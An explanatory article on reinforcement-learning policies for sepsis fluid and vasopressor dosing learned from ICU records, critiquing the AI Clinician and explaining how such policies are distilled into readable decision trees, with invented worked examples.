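# Readable decision-tree policies for sepsis and intensive-care treatment learned from patient records

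## Sepsis, intensive-care records and what a treatment policy is

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. Many patients with sepsis need intensive care, where clinicians support the circulation with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and support breathing with a ventilator. The right amount and timing of each treatment are still disputed. Over the past decade, researchers have searched the electronic records of past intensive-care patients for better dosing rules. The best-known result is the AI Clinician, a 2018 system for dosing fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. Many of these rules are large tables or neural networks that no clinician can read. Some researchers have therefore written their rules as decision trees, which are chains of yes/no questions that end in a recommended treatment,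 or as lists of if-then rules.

*The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) gives the definition that most of this research uses. No single test detects sepsis, so clinicians identify it by a suspected infection and a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which grades the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from 0 to 4 each. More than 10% of these patients die in hospital. Septic shock is the most severe form. Even after adequate fluid, the patient needs a vasopressor to keep mean arterial pressure (the average blood pressure over a heartbeat) at 65 mm Hg or more, and has blood lactate, a marker of disturbed metabolism, above 2 mmol/L. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital.

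### Fluids, vasopressors and ventilators

In septic shock the blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure falls, and the organs receive too little blood. Intravenous fluid, usually a salt solution, refills the vessels so that the heart has more to pump. Vasopressors narrow the vessels. Norepinephrine is the usual first choice, with vasopressin as an addition, according to the ICU Management & Practice (2026) summary of that year's international guideline.

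Too little fluid leaves the circulation underfilled and the organs short of oxygen, while too much leaks into the lungs and other tissues. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) reviews the objections to the long-standing first dose of 30 mL per kilogram of body weight, about two litres for a 70 kg adult. Some patients in septic shock have widened blood vessels but no shortage of fluid, and a large dose can weaken their heart muscle, damage the vessel lining and reduce the delivery of oxygen. In a trial in Africa, patients given aggressive fluid treatment had worse breathing and more deaths, though hospitals with better monitoring may see less harm. Later trials in well-equipped hospitals found no difference in mortality between generous and sparing fluids after the initial treatment.

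Vasopressor doses can also be too low or too high. Too low a dose leaves blood pressure low, which harms the kidneys and other organs, while too high a dose can cut the blood supply to the fingers or gut and disturb the heart's rhythm. Fluids and vasopressors also affect each other, since a vasopressor can bring blood pressure up to target in a patient who still lacks fluid.

Clinicians have to keep adjusting these doses. A litre of fluid that helped at hour two may be harmful at hour ten, when the vessels are full and fluid is building up in the lungs, and a nurse can change a norepinephrine infusion within minutes. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) identifies the distinguishing feature of the problem as the effect of each choice on both the patient's future health and the treatments still available. It also notes that clinicians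 differ widely in how they manage sepsis. Learning from records depends on this variation, because it means that similar patients received different doses.

Clinicians face the same kind of repeated choice with ventilator settings. The tidal volume, the amount of air in each breath, must be large enough to clear carbon dioxide but small enough not to overstretch the lungs. Positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP) is the pressure the machine keeps in the lungs at the end of each breath out. It stops small air sacs from collapsing, but high levels can overstretch the healthier parts of the lung and hinder the return of blood to the heart. The inspired oxygen fraction is the share of oxygen in the gas, from 21% (ordinary air) to 100%. Long exposure to high concentrations can injure the lungs.

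### What the records hold

Most of the patients in this research come from three public databases in the United States, which hold de-identified records from routine hospital care.

| | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV (version 3) | eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One, in Boston | The same one | 208 |
| Years | 2001–2012 | 2008–2022 | 2014–2015 |
| Stays | 53,423 (adults) | 94,458 | 200,859 |
| Patients | 38,597 (adults) | 65,366 | 139,367 |
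| Deaths on record | In hospital and after discharge | Up to one year after discharge | Up to discharge |

*MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes a database in which nurses verified vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure about once an hour. Each hospital admission has on average 4,579 charted observations and 380 laboratory results. The hospital changed its bedside software during the period the database covers, and the two systems stored fluid intake so differently that Johnson and colleagues left it in separate tables, which researchers must reconcile before studying fluid dosing.

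*MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a more precise successor to MIMIC-III. Each infusion has a start, an end, a rate and an amount. Each bedside measurement has the time it applies to and the time staff confirmed it. Frequent vital signs are recorded only during intensive care, so there is less data on the hours before it. In the documentation, *MIMIC-IV*, Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) warn that the team did not clean the data and that implausible values may occur. The two Boston databases also share the years 2008 to 2012, and their patient identifiers do not match. A researcher who learns a rule on MIMIC-III and tests it on MIMIC-IV may therefore be testing it on some of the same people, unless the study uses a subset the database team published to avoid this.

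The eICU database, described in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018), covers far more hospitals and has more gaps. Monitors measured vital signs every minute, and the archive keeps the median of every five minutes, with no human check. Only 23% of stays have continuous blood pressure readings from a line in an artery. Infusion records, which list vasopressors, come from 152 of the 208 hospitals and cover at least 60% of stays in only about 16% of hospitals. Low coverage does not prove that doses are missing, because not every patient needs an infusion, but a researcher cannot easily tell a patient who received no vasopressor from one whose vasopressor nobody entered.

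The numeric tables in all three databases record the dose a patient received but not the reason for it. If a clinician wrote down the reason, it is in free text. MIMIC-III includes progress notes, the notes released with MIMIC-IV are discharge summaries and radiology reports, and the eICU team deleted free-text notes to protect privacy.

### A patient as a sequence of decisions

A policy is a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment, or to probabilities over treatments. The clinicians' recorded decisions also amount to a policy, which researchers call the behaviour policy. To search for a better one, researchers must first convert the records into a form an algorithm can use. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) did this in the usual way for 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III.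 They divided each stay into 4-hour windows and summarised 47 features in each, including age, vital signs and laboratory results.

The state is the summary of the patient at the start of a window, and the action is the treatment given during that window. Gottesman and colleagues sorted fluid doses into five levels, one for no dose and four ranges with equal numbers of recorded doses. They did the same for vasopressors, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions. The reward is a number that scores the outcome. In the last window it is +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, and in every earlier window it is zero.

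The following patient is invented. The stay lasts 24 hours, or six windows, and the patient survives.

| Window | Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) | Lactate (mmol/L) | Fluid given (mL) | Norepinephrine (µg/kg/min) | Reward | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 4.1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 77.4 |
| 2 | 61 | 3.6 | 500 | 0.05 | 0 | 81.5 |
| 3 | 66 | 2.9 | 250 | 0.10 | 0 | 85.7 |
| 4 | 68 | 2.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 90.3 |
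| 5 | 72 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 95.0 |
| 6 | 76 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | +100 | 100.0 |

The last column applies discounting, which makes a distant reward count for less than a near one. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.95, the reward shrinks by 5% for every window between the decision and the outcome, so the +100 is worth 0.95⁵ × 100 = 77.4 at the first decision. If the patient had died, the figures in the column would be the same but negative. Discounting has the odd side effect of penalizing a late death less than an early one and rewarding a late recovery less than an early one.

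Each stay has one outcome, which is credited to all six decisions, including any that did harm. Comparing whole stays cannot separate the effects of these decisions, because 25 possible actions in each of six windows give about 244 million sequences, and the cohort has fewer than 20,000 patients. Most researchers therefore model the stay as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, and assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An algorithm can then pool all windows in which patients were in the same state, whatever came before.

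This requires the state to contain everything that matters from the past. In the table, the patient in window 4 has already received 1,750 mL. Another patient with the same pressure and lactate might have received none, and the next litre could affect the two quite differently. Gottesman and colleagues ask whether the state should include the last vasopressor dose, the total so far, or each dose separately, and say the answer depends on the clinical problem.

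Within an MDP, the Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total future reward, discounted, of taking that action and following a given policy afterwards. In symbols, for a policy π that names one action per state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the immediate reward, P is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Suppose that in window 5 the choice is between halving the norepinephrine dose and leaving it unchanged. The next window is the last, and it brings either a stable state, from which 95% of patients survive, or a relapse, from which 60% do. The Q-values there are 95 − 5 = 90 and 60 − 40 = 20. If halving the dose leads to the stable state in 80% of cases, its Q-value is 0.95 × (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20) = 72.2. If leaving it unchanged does so in 60%, its Q-value is 58.9, and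 an algorithm that maximises Q-values will recommend halving. But the 80% comes from the records. If clinicians halved the dose mainly in patients who already looked better, part of the apparent benefit is due to those patients' better condition, not the smaller dose.

Averaged over patients, the discounted return gives the value of a whole policy, the figure that most studies report. Gottesman and colleagues offer a way to translate it back into deaths. With 21% mortality and an average of 13 windows, the clinicians' own policy has a value of about 0.95¹³ × (79 − 21), or 30. (They discount once more than the table above does, which changes little.)

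The choice of reward matters as much as the arithmetic. Patients care about survival, but it is known only once, at the end. Blood pressure can be rewarded in every time window, but Gottesman and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for blood pressure might reach the target by giving vasopressors at doses that cause long-term harm. The survival reward also depends on the database. A patient who leaves hospital alive and dies on day 60 counts as +100 if the study stops at discharge, as it must with eICU, and as −100 if it counts deaths within 90 days.

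An algorithm learning to play a game can try bad moves, but nobody may try doses on patients in that way without evidence that they could be better than current care. Researchers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy for a sequence of decisions from a fixed set of past records. If clinicians never gave a certain dose to a certain kind of patient, the records contain no outcomes for it, and the algorithm can only extrapolate from other cases. Researchers also have to test the finished policy on past records, so they rely on off-policy evaluation, a family of methods for estimating a policy's value from patients who received other treatment.

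### How to read a tree

The tree below is invented and should not be used to treat patients. Suppose an algorithm produced it from 1,000 septic patients with 12,000 windows in total. A clinician would apply it every four hours, starting from the top question each time. Each end point, or leaf, gives one recommendation for the next window.

```
Is mean arterial pressure below 65 mm Hg?
|
+-- Yes: Has the patient received 30 mL/kg of fluid or more so far?
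|     +-- Yes: LEAF A  no fluid, norepinephrine 0.15 µg/kg/min
|     |                (1,400 windows, 310 patients)
|     +-- No:  LEAF B  500 mL fluid, norepinephrine 0.05 µg/kg/min
|                      (900 windows, 420 patients)
|
+-- No:  Is lactate above 8 mmol/L?
      +-- Yes: LEAF C  1,000 mL fluid, no norepinephrine
      |                (60 windows, 19 patients)
      +-- No:  LEAF D  no fluid, no norepinephrine
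                       (9,640 windows, 940 patients)
```

The variables are the easiest thing to check, and the missing ones matter as much as those present. This tree uses blood pressure, fluid given so far and lactate, but not the patient's current norepinephrine dose. A patient whose pressure is 66 mm Hg only because of a high dose of norepinephrine therefore reaches leaf D, where the recommendation is to stop the drug. An intensive-care nurse would see this mistake at once, but it could go unnoticed in a table of Q-values for hundreds of states.

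Readers can compare a tree's thresholds with medical knowledge. The 65 mm Hg in the top question matches the figure that Singer and colleagues use to identify septic shock. The lactate threshold of 8 mmol/L is four times theirs, so a patient with a pressure of 70 and a lactate of 6 receives nothing, and a reader should ask why. The sharp cutoff is also suspicious. This patient gets norepinephrine at 64 mm Hg and none at 65, although pressure readings can drift by more than 1 mm Hg within a few minutes.

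Each leaf has to give a dose that a clinician could order. Leaf A gives an exact figure, but trees built on the 25 actions above would give only a level. The highest level covers the top quarter of recorded doses, from fairly high to extreme, so a clinician who reads "vasopressor level 5" still has to choose a rate.

Finally, a leaf's survival rate is less certain when few patients reached it. Leaf C has 60 windows, but they come from only 19 people. If 15 of the 19 survived, the survival rate is 79%, but the data would fit a true rate anywhere from about 54% to 94%. If only two of the 19 received the recommended litre of fluid without norepinephrine, the recommendation at leaf C rests on those two patients' outcomes.

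## How the AI Clinician grouped patients into 750 states

The AI Clinician is a lookup table with 750 rows. Each row stands for one kind of patient and gives one dose of fluid and one of vasopressor. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, reported that the table's treatments were better than those clinicians chose, and many later researchers copied its set-up.

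### The patients and their measurements

Komorowski and colleagues learned the policy from 17,083 MIMIC-III admissions of adults who met the Sepsis-3 definition. They tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 hospitals in the eICU Research Institute database, the restricted archive from which the public eICU database was sampled. They left out 331 of the archive's 459 intensive-care units because staff there recorded fluids or vasopressors too rarely. They also left out patients who came off vasopressors at the end of the recorded period and died within 24 hours, because clinicians seemed to have withdrawn treatment and so were no longer trying to prolong life.

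The AI Clinician team took each MIMIC-III patient's records from 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it and divided them into 4-hour windows, giving at most 18 per patient. Each window has 48 variables, covering demographics, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, treatments received and fluid balance. The team averaged repeated readings such as heart rate and summed quantities such as urine output. When a value was missing, they carried the last one forward for a limited time, then filled the remaining gaps from similar patients. Averaging over four hours can introduce error by mixing readings from before and after a dose.

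### Clustering

With 48 variables, almost no two windows are identical, so the team grouped similar windows in order to count what happened to patients in similar conditions. They used k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the data, assigns each window to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its windows, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Each cluster is a state of the Markov decision process. The team chose 750 states using statistical criteria that weigh fit against complexity. With more than 1,000, many states would have had very few windows.

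The following invented example uses two variables and three states. Pressure and lactate have different units, so the distance calculation divides differences in pressure by 10 and differences in lactate by 1.5, roughly the typical spread of each. The last column gives the distance from a patient with a pressure of 61 mm Hg and a lactate of 3.7 mmol/L.

| State | Mean arterial pressure at centre (mm Hg) | Lactate at centre (mmol/L) | Distance from the patient |
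|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 4.3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 66 | 2.2 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 80 | 1.0 | 2.62 |

The patient belongs to state 1. Two patients with exactly these readings would both be in state 1 and get the same dose, even if patient A was improving and patient B was getting worse. Four hours ago, for example, patient A might have had a pressure of 50 and a lactate of 5.5, and patient B a pressure of 72 and a lactate of 1.9.

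The grouping can also distort what the algorithm learns about doses. Suppose state 1 holds 50 improving patients like A, who each have a 90% chance of surviving whatever the dose, and 50 worsening patients like B, who each have a 50% chance. Clinicians give a low dose of norepinephrine to 45 of the improving patients and 5 of the worsening ones, and a high dose to the rest. On average, 43 of the 50 low-dose patients survive (86%), against 27 of the 50 high-dose patients (54%). The algorithm would recommend the low dose to everyone in state 1, although the dose made no difference. The records contained the earlier readings that separate A from B, but the clustering discarded them.

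The real system keeps some history, because its variables include fluid balance and the treatments received. But fluid balance does not show whether blood pressure is rising or falling. Komorowski and colleagues checked one consequence of the Markov assumption, that the time a patient has already spent in a state should not affect the chance of leaving it. The data fitted this well in virtually all states. The check covers only how quickly patients leave, so the data would still pass it if patients like A and B left state 1 at the same rate in opposite directions.

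### From doses to a policy

The actions are the 25 dose combinations described earlier. The fluid dose is the total given over the window, and the vasopressor dose is the highest given in that window, converted to an equivalent dose of norepinephrine.

| Level | Fluid in 4 hours (mL) | Vasopressor (µg/kg/min) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
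| 5 | Over 530 | Over 0.45 |

When the policy recommends a level, the suggested dose is the median of the recorded doses in that level.

The team estimated the transition probabilities by counting. If clinicians took a certain action in a certain state 40 times, and 10 of those patients were in state 2 four hours later, the estimated probability of moving to state 2 is 25%. The counts are often small. The 13,666 patients used for learning had about 14 windows each, or roughly 197,000 in total, spread over 750 × 25 = 18,750 combinations of state and action. That is an average of about ten windows per combination, and many have far fewer because clinicians mostly use a few actions. To keep the policy close to normal practice, the team excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times.

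Policy iteration then turns the counts into a policy. It starts with an arbitrary action in each state and computes the value of every state under that policy. It then switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value, recomputes the values, and repeats until no switch improves the policy. The rewards were again +100 for survival and −100 for death, here measured at 90 days. A discount factor of 0.99 made a late death count almost as much as an early one.

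*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), a reply to a critique by Jeter and colleagues, describes a simulation of 2.5 million virtual patients who moved between the states under the clinicians' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average stay was 14.51 windows, compared with 14.42. The 2018 paper gives 18.9% for mortality at 90 days, and the reply does not explain the difference. A model built by counting transitions will reproduce the average outcome of its source records almost regardless of how well its states describe patients, so the match is weak evidence that the model predicts what would happen under different doses.

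The reply also addressed the worry that the policy recommends rare treatments. In 513 of the 750 states, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. A state of average size has about 260 windows, so in the other 237 states the recommendation would typically be based on 13 windows or fewer, some of them possibly from the same patient.

### Choosing one model out of 500

K-means starts from random centres, so a new run gives different clusters and a different policy. Komorowski and colleagues built 500 models, each from a random 80% of the MIMIC-III patients. They scored each model on the remaining 20% using weighted importance sampling, which reweights past patients by how likely the new policy was to treat them as their clinicians did. If the policy always chose the same action in a given state, a patient would get zero weight as soon as a clinician did anything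 else, so the team assumed that it chose its recommended action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. They estimated the uncertainty of each score by redrawing patients at random many times, and kept the model with the highest lower 95% confidence limit.

The paper shows this lower limit rising above the upper limit for clinicians once the team had built enough models. This is limited evidence that the AI is better, because the best of many noisy scores rises with the number of tries even when the candidates are equally good. The test on the second database avoids this problem because the team chose the model using MIMIC-III alone. The team also scored a fixed AI policy against 500 different estimates of the clinicians' behaviour policy, one per clustering, and the AI policy's lower limit was above the clinicians' upper limit in 66.4% of them.

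### The results published in 2018

On the second database, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the clinicians, on a scale from −100 to +100. According to the abstract, the value of the AI's treatment was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the policy.

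The team also compared recorded doses with those the policy recommended. Vasopressor doses were very close to the recommendation 58% of the time and fluid doses 36% of the time, and mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched. When vasopressor doses differed, clinicians had given less than recommended in 75% of cases. Patients who received less than recommended were short by a median of 0.13 µg/kg/min.

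In 2018 these results looked like strong evidence for a new way of finding treatments. Wighton wrote in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, an article for Imperial College London, where the lead researchers worked, that the system could "predict the best treatment strategy for patients". The researchers themselves asked for prospective trials, and in their reply called the work a proof of concept that was nowhere near ready to dose patients.

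The size of the estimated benefit should have raised doubts. Ignoring discounting, a value of 84.5 means about 92 survivors and 8 deaths per 100 patients, and discounting lowers the implied number of deaths further. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died. The policy would have had to at least halve sepsis deaths by changing two treatments, yet Komorowski and colleagues noted that new sepsis treatments had uniformly failed to reduce mortality for more than a decade. The estimate also depends on patients whose clinicians happened to act like the policy, and there may be few of them.

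The mortality comparison used each patient's average dose difference, so a patient who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. The team acknowledged this flaw in 2019. Mildly ill patients also tend to match a recommendation of no drug, and to survive.

### Why 750 rows are hard to read

The 2018 abstract described the AI Clinician's decisions as "clinically interpretable", based on a ranking of variables. The team trained random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, to predict when clinicians and the policy would give each drug, and then measured which variables mattered most. The rankings contained sensible clinical measurements, but they do not explain individual recommendations. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the method gives no interpretability for individual patients.

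A printed table of the 750 states would contain 36,000 numbers, because each state is defined by a centre with 48 coordinates, many of them on standardised or logarithmic scales. To find a patient's state, a clinician would have to compute the distance to each of the 750 centres. The result would be a number such as 412, with no threshold to check against medical knowledge. If the patient moved to state 87 in the next window, the clinician could not easily tell which measurement had caused the change. The state numbers are also arbitrary, because another run of k-means would produce different states.

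A decision tree can describe the clusters. Every window is already labelled with its state, so an algorithm can find the yes/no question about one measurement that best separates the labels, split the windows by the answer, and repeat. In the example above, the questions "Is pressure below 62?" and "Is pressure below 73?" separate the centres of the three states, but not every patient. Someone with a pressure of 63 and a lactate of 4.3 is much closer to state 1 than to state 2 (a distance of 0.50 against 1.43), but the tree would put them in state 2. A further question about lactate would correct this.

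Each correction makes the tree larger. A tree that describes all 750 states needs at least 750 leaves, and classifying some patients would take ten or more questions. Researchers can merge states that have the same recommended dose, or grow a small tree that separates one state from the rest. Either tree helps a reader see which patients a row covers, but the reason for the dose is still in the transition counts.

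### How much design choices change the policy

The AI Clinician depended on many choices, including the length of each time window and the outcome to reward. Lu, Shahn and colleagues tested how much such choices matter in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, using 7,956 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from the patient's data, so their results do not measure the instability of the 750-state table, although its designers faced several of the same choices. The baseline used 1-hour windows, a summary of the patient's full history, and a short-term reward when the predicted risk of death fell. They then changed one thing at a time and compared how often each policy recommended each dose.

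| Policy | Windows with no vasopressor | Windows with no fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, 1-hour windows | 84% | 60% |
| Baseline | 40% | 68% |
| Baseline, range over random restarts | 27–48% | 61–75% |
| Different type of network for summarising history | 23% | 61% |
| Past treatment left out | 0% | Under 0.1% |
| Clinicians, 4-hour windows | 74% | 51% |
| Baseline with 4-hour windows | 29% | 32% |

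Leaving past treatment out of the state had the largest effect, and the policy then gave a vasopressor in every window. Without earlier doses in the state, an algorithm cannot link them to the harm they do over time, so heavy treatment looks better than it is. The AI Clinician's variables include treatments received, so this error applies to it less.

When Lu and colleagues restarted training and changed only the random numbers that initialise the network, the share of windows without a vasopressor ranged from 27% to 48%. The resulting policies had similar estimated values, so there was no good reason in the data to prefer one of them. Switching to a reward based on long-term survival and organ function produced larger fluid doses and even more variation between restarts. Lu and colleagues had no correct answer to compare any of these results with, and they concluded that people should be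 sceptical of any single implementation.

They also found that the baseline policy treated mild cases more aggressively than clinicians did and severe cases less aggressively. Among patients with a SOFA score below 5, it was 5 to 7 times as likely as clinicians to give a vasopressor. Clinicians often gave the sickest patients the highest doses, which the policy rarely did. One likely reason is that sick patients who receive high doses often die, and the algorithm attributes their deaths to the doses.

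### Later models with clusters

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) rebuilt the AI Clinician's model as a public benchmark, a simulated environment for comparing reinforcement-learning algorithms. It has 716 states and the same 25 actions. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting, so a policy's value is the share of simulated patients who survive under it.

Their most important change was raising the threshold for rare actions from 5 to 20, so they allowed an action in a state only if clinicians had taken it there more than 20 times. They also built a second version with the old threshold for comparison.

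| Policy | Survival, threshold 20 | Survival, threshold 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of action | 78% | 74% |
| Clinicians' estimated policy | 78% | 77% |
| Best possible policy | 88% | 96% |

Survival in the real data was 77%. Choudhary and colleagues considered 96% unreasonably high and suggested that the best policy relied on rare actions that had turned out well by chance. If a treatment has no effect and each patient has a 77% chance of survival, everyone in a group of five will survive 27% of the time, and everyone in a group of twenty about 0.5% of the time. An algorithm that searches thousands of combinations for the best results will therefore find many lucky groups of five. To test their explanation, the team removed allowed actions at random. The results varied more in the version with the lower threshold, as they would if its best policy depended on a few lucky transitions.

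The higher threshold does not show whether the remaining gain is real. In the benchmark, choosing at random among common treatments gives the same survival as the clinicians' policy. Choudhary and colleagues take this to mean that most common treatments are reasonable. It could also mean that the states are too coarse to show why clinicians chose one treatment over another. Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing medical conclusions from the benchmark. They note that a policy based only on the current state may change vasopressor doses abruptly, which can cause high blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm.

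Kumar, Saran and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, used clusters only to sort patients by risk and left the treatment decision to a neural network. They found 124 clusters among 27,799 stays from MIMIC-III and eICU and merged them into three groups by 48-hour mortality. Low-risk patients get no intervention, high-risk patients go straight to clinicians, and the learned policy advises on those in between.

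Three risk groups are much easier to read than 750 states, but the groups look doubtful. In 39 of the 124 clusters every patient died, yet two of those clusters also appear in the low-risk list. The clustering used each patient's whole sequence of measurements, with zeros added to make the sequences equally long. The number of zeros may reveal how long the stay lasted, which nobody knows when a patient arrives.

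The neural network in Kumar and colleagues' system chooses among no treatment, fluids, vasopressors or both. Its attention mechanism assigns a weight to each of 30 measurements, and a plot of these weights shows which ones influenced a decision most. The network reached 80% accuracy, and 83% when combined with two other models. Accuracy here appears to mean agreement with the treatment that clinicians gave, so it is not evidence that patients would do better. When the network recommended fluids alone, it agreed with the records only 5% of the time. A language model writes a short justification for each recommendation, using the patient's data, the chosen treatment and retrieved medical text. Because the treatment has already been chosen, the language model can write a plausible justification for a wrong choice.

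## Copying a trained policy into a decision tree

Researchers can train a simple model, such as a decision tree, to reproduce the choices of a complex policy, a technique known as distillation. The complex policy, called the teacher, can be a table, a neural network or anything else that returns a treatment for a given set of measurements. A tree trained this way gives the reader a treatment rule, which a tree that describes the AI Clinician's 750 clusters does not.

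### The procedure

With a sepsis policy learned from records, the steps are as follows.

1. Run the teacher on every recorded window and note the dose it recommends. A cohort with 200,000 windows yields 200,000 pairs of state and action. The doses that patients actually received play no part.
2. Set aside some of the patients for testing. The split has to be by patient, because neighbouring windows from one stay are nearly identical, and a tree fitted to windows 4 and 6 would look better than it is when tested on window 5.
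3. Fit a classification tree to the remaining pairs. The usual algorithm, CART, works like the one for describing clusters, but the label on each window is the teacher's recommendation. Each leaf takes the action that the teacher recommended there most often.
4. Prune the tree by removing the questions that add least to its accuracy.
5. Measure fidelity on the patients set aside: the number of windows in which tree and teacher choose the same action, divided by the number of windows.

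Unpruned trees quickly become too large to read. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), a study of controllers for cooperating agents, trees fitted to 100,000 state-action pairs had about 1,800 leaves at a depth of 15 questions and 4,200 at a depth of 20. A tree of depth four has at most 16 leaves and fits on a page, but it usually copies the trained policy less closely.

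### What a fidelity of 95% can hide

In an invented example, researchers test a pruned four-leaf tree on 10,000 windows from 700 patients, and it agrees with its teacher in 9,500 windows. The last column gives the teacher's Q-value for its own action minus its Q-value for the tree's action, averaged over the windows in each leaf.

| Leaf | Windows | Patients | Fidelity | Q-value lost per window |
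|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pressure 65 mm Hg or more, lactate 2 mmol/L or less | 6,400 | 640 | 99.9% | Under 0.01 |
| B: pressure 65 or more, lactate above 2 | 2,000 | 380 | 99.7% | Under 0.01 |
| C: pressure 55 to 64 | 1,000 | 260 | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| D: pressure below 55 (profound shock) | 600 | 85 | 20.0% | 9.6 |
| All | 10,000 | 700 | 95.0% | 0.58 |

Of the 500 disagreements, 480 are in leaf D, which covers patients in profound shock. Because that leaf holds only 6% of the windows, a tree could disagree with the teacher on every one of them and still reach 94% agreement overall. If the teacher's Q-values are right, a loss of 9.6 on the scale from −100 to +100 means that a single decision lowers the chance of survival by nearly five percentage points.

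Fidelity, Q-value loss and a count of the teacher's actions for each leaf would show where the tree copies the teacher poorly. If the teacher chose among six dose combinations in a leaf of 600 time windows, and the most common one accounted for 120, the tree is missing a question that the teacher's choice depends on. The size of the disagreements also matters, because fidelity counts a disagreement between the two highest vasopressor levels the same as one between the highest level and none.

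Even per-leaf fidelity can mislead, because pruning decides where the leaves are. If the algorithm removed the question that separates C from D and gave both groups the dose from leaf C, which the teacher never recommends in profound shock, overall fidelity would fall only from 95.0% to 93.8%. The merged leaf would have a fidelity of 62%, but fidelity for the patients in shock would be zero. Researchers should therefore also report fidelity for clinically defined groups, such as all windows with a pressure below 55.

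High agreement between a tree and its teacher policy can also reflect an easy task. In Lu and colleagues' data, clinicians gave no vasopressor in about three out of four 4-hour windows. If the teacher withheld the drug at a similar rate, a single-leaf tree that never recommends it would match the teacher about three-quarters of the time.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tackled the problem of rare but important states in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, which introduced an algorithm called VIPER. They wanted trees because a computer can prove facts about a tree's behaviour much faster than it can for a neural network. VIPER gives each state a weight:

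w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the expected future reward if the teacher makes every decision from state s onwards, and the minimum is the lowest Q-value of any available action. The weight is the expected reward lost by taking the worst action in s. VIPER samples training examples in proportion to these weights and then fits the tree with CART as usual.

In the example above, suppose the teacher's Q-values range from 0 to 40 in leaf D and from 88 to 90 in every window outside it. The weights are then 40 for windows in leaf D and 2 for the rest. The shock windows in leaf D make up 6% of the records but about 56% of the resampled training set, so a tree that handled them poorly would fit that set badly, and CART would use more of its splits on them.

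Bastani and colleagues also proved that fidelity, meaning how often a policy agrees with the teacher, can favour the worse of two policies. Their example amounts to a corridor with the start in the middle, a door to a large prize near the left end, and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The teacher walks left and goes through the door. A policy that always walks left agrees with the teacher at every step except the door, but it misses the door and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right earns nearly as much as the teacher but has lower fidelity, because it disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere.

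On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) that reached the maximum score of 21. DAgger, an older algorithm that ignores Q-values, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. Even 769 nodes are far too many to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can trace the rules behind any single action of a VIPER tree but cannot work through a deep tree by hand.

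The weighting needs no new data, so researchers can use it with intensive-care records. But it depends on the lowest Q-value among 25 dose combinations, which will often belong to a combination that clinicians never gave to such patients, so the teacher's estimate for it is a guess. Taking the minimum only over doses that clinicians gave reasonably often would be safer.

### Why VIPER has to run the tree

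VIPER takes a second idea from DAgger. A tree that copies its teacher imperfectly will sometimes make a mistake and reach a situation the teacher would have avoided. The training data contain few such situations, so the tree is more likely to make another mistake, and the errors build up.

To correct this, VIPER first runs the teacher, records the states it reaches and fits a tree. It then runs that tree, labels each state the tree reaches with the action the teacher would have taken, adds these pairs to the data and fits a new tree. It repeats this over many rounds and keeps the best tree. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten games each.

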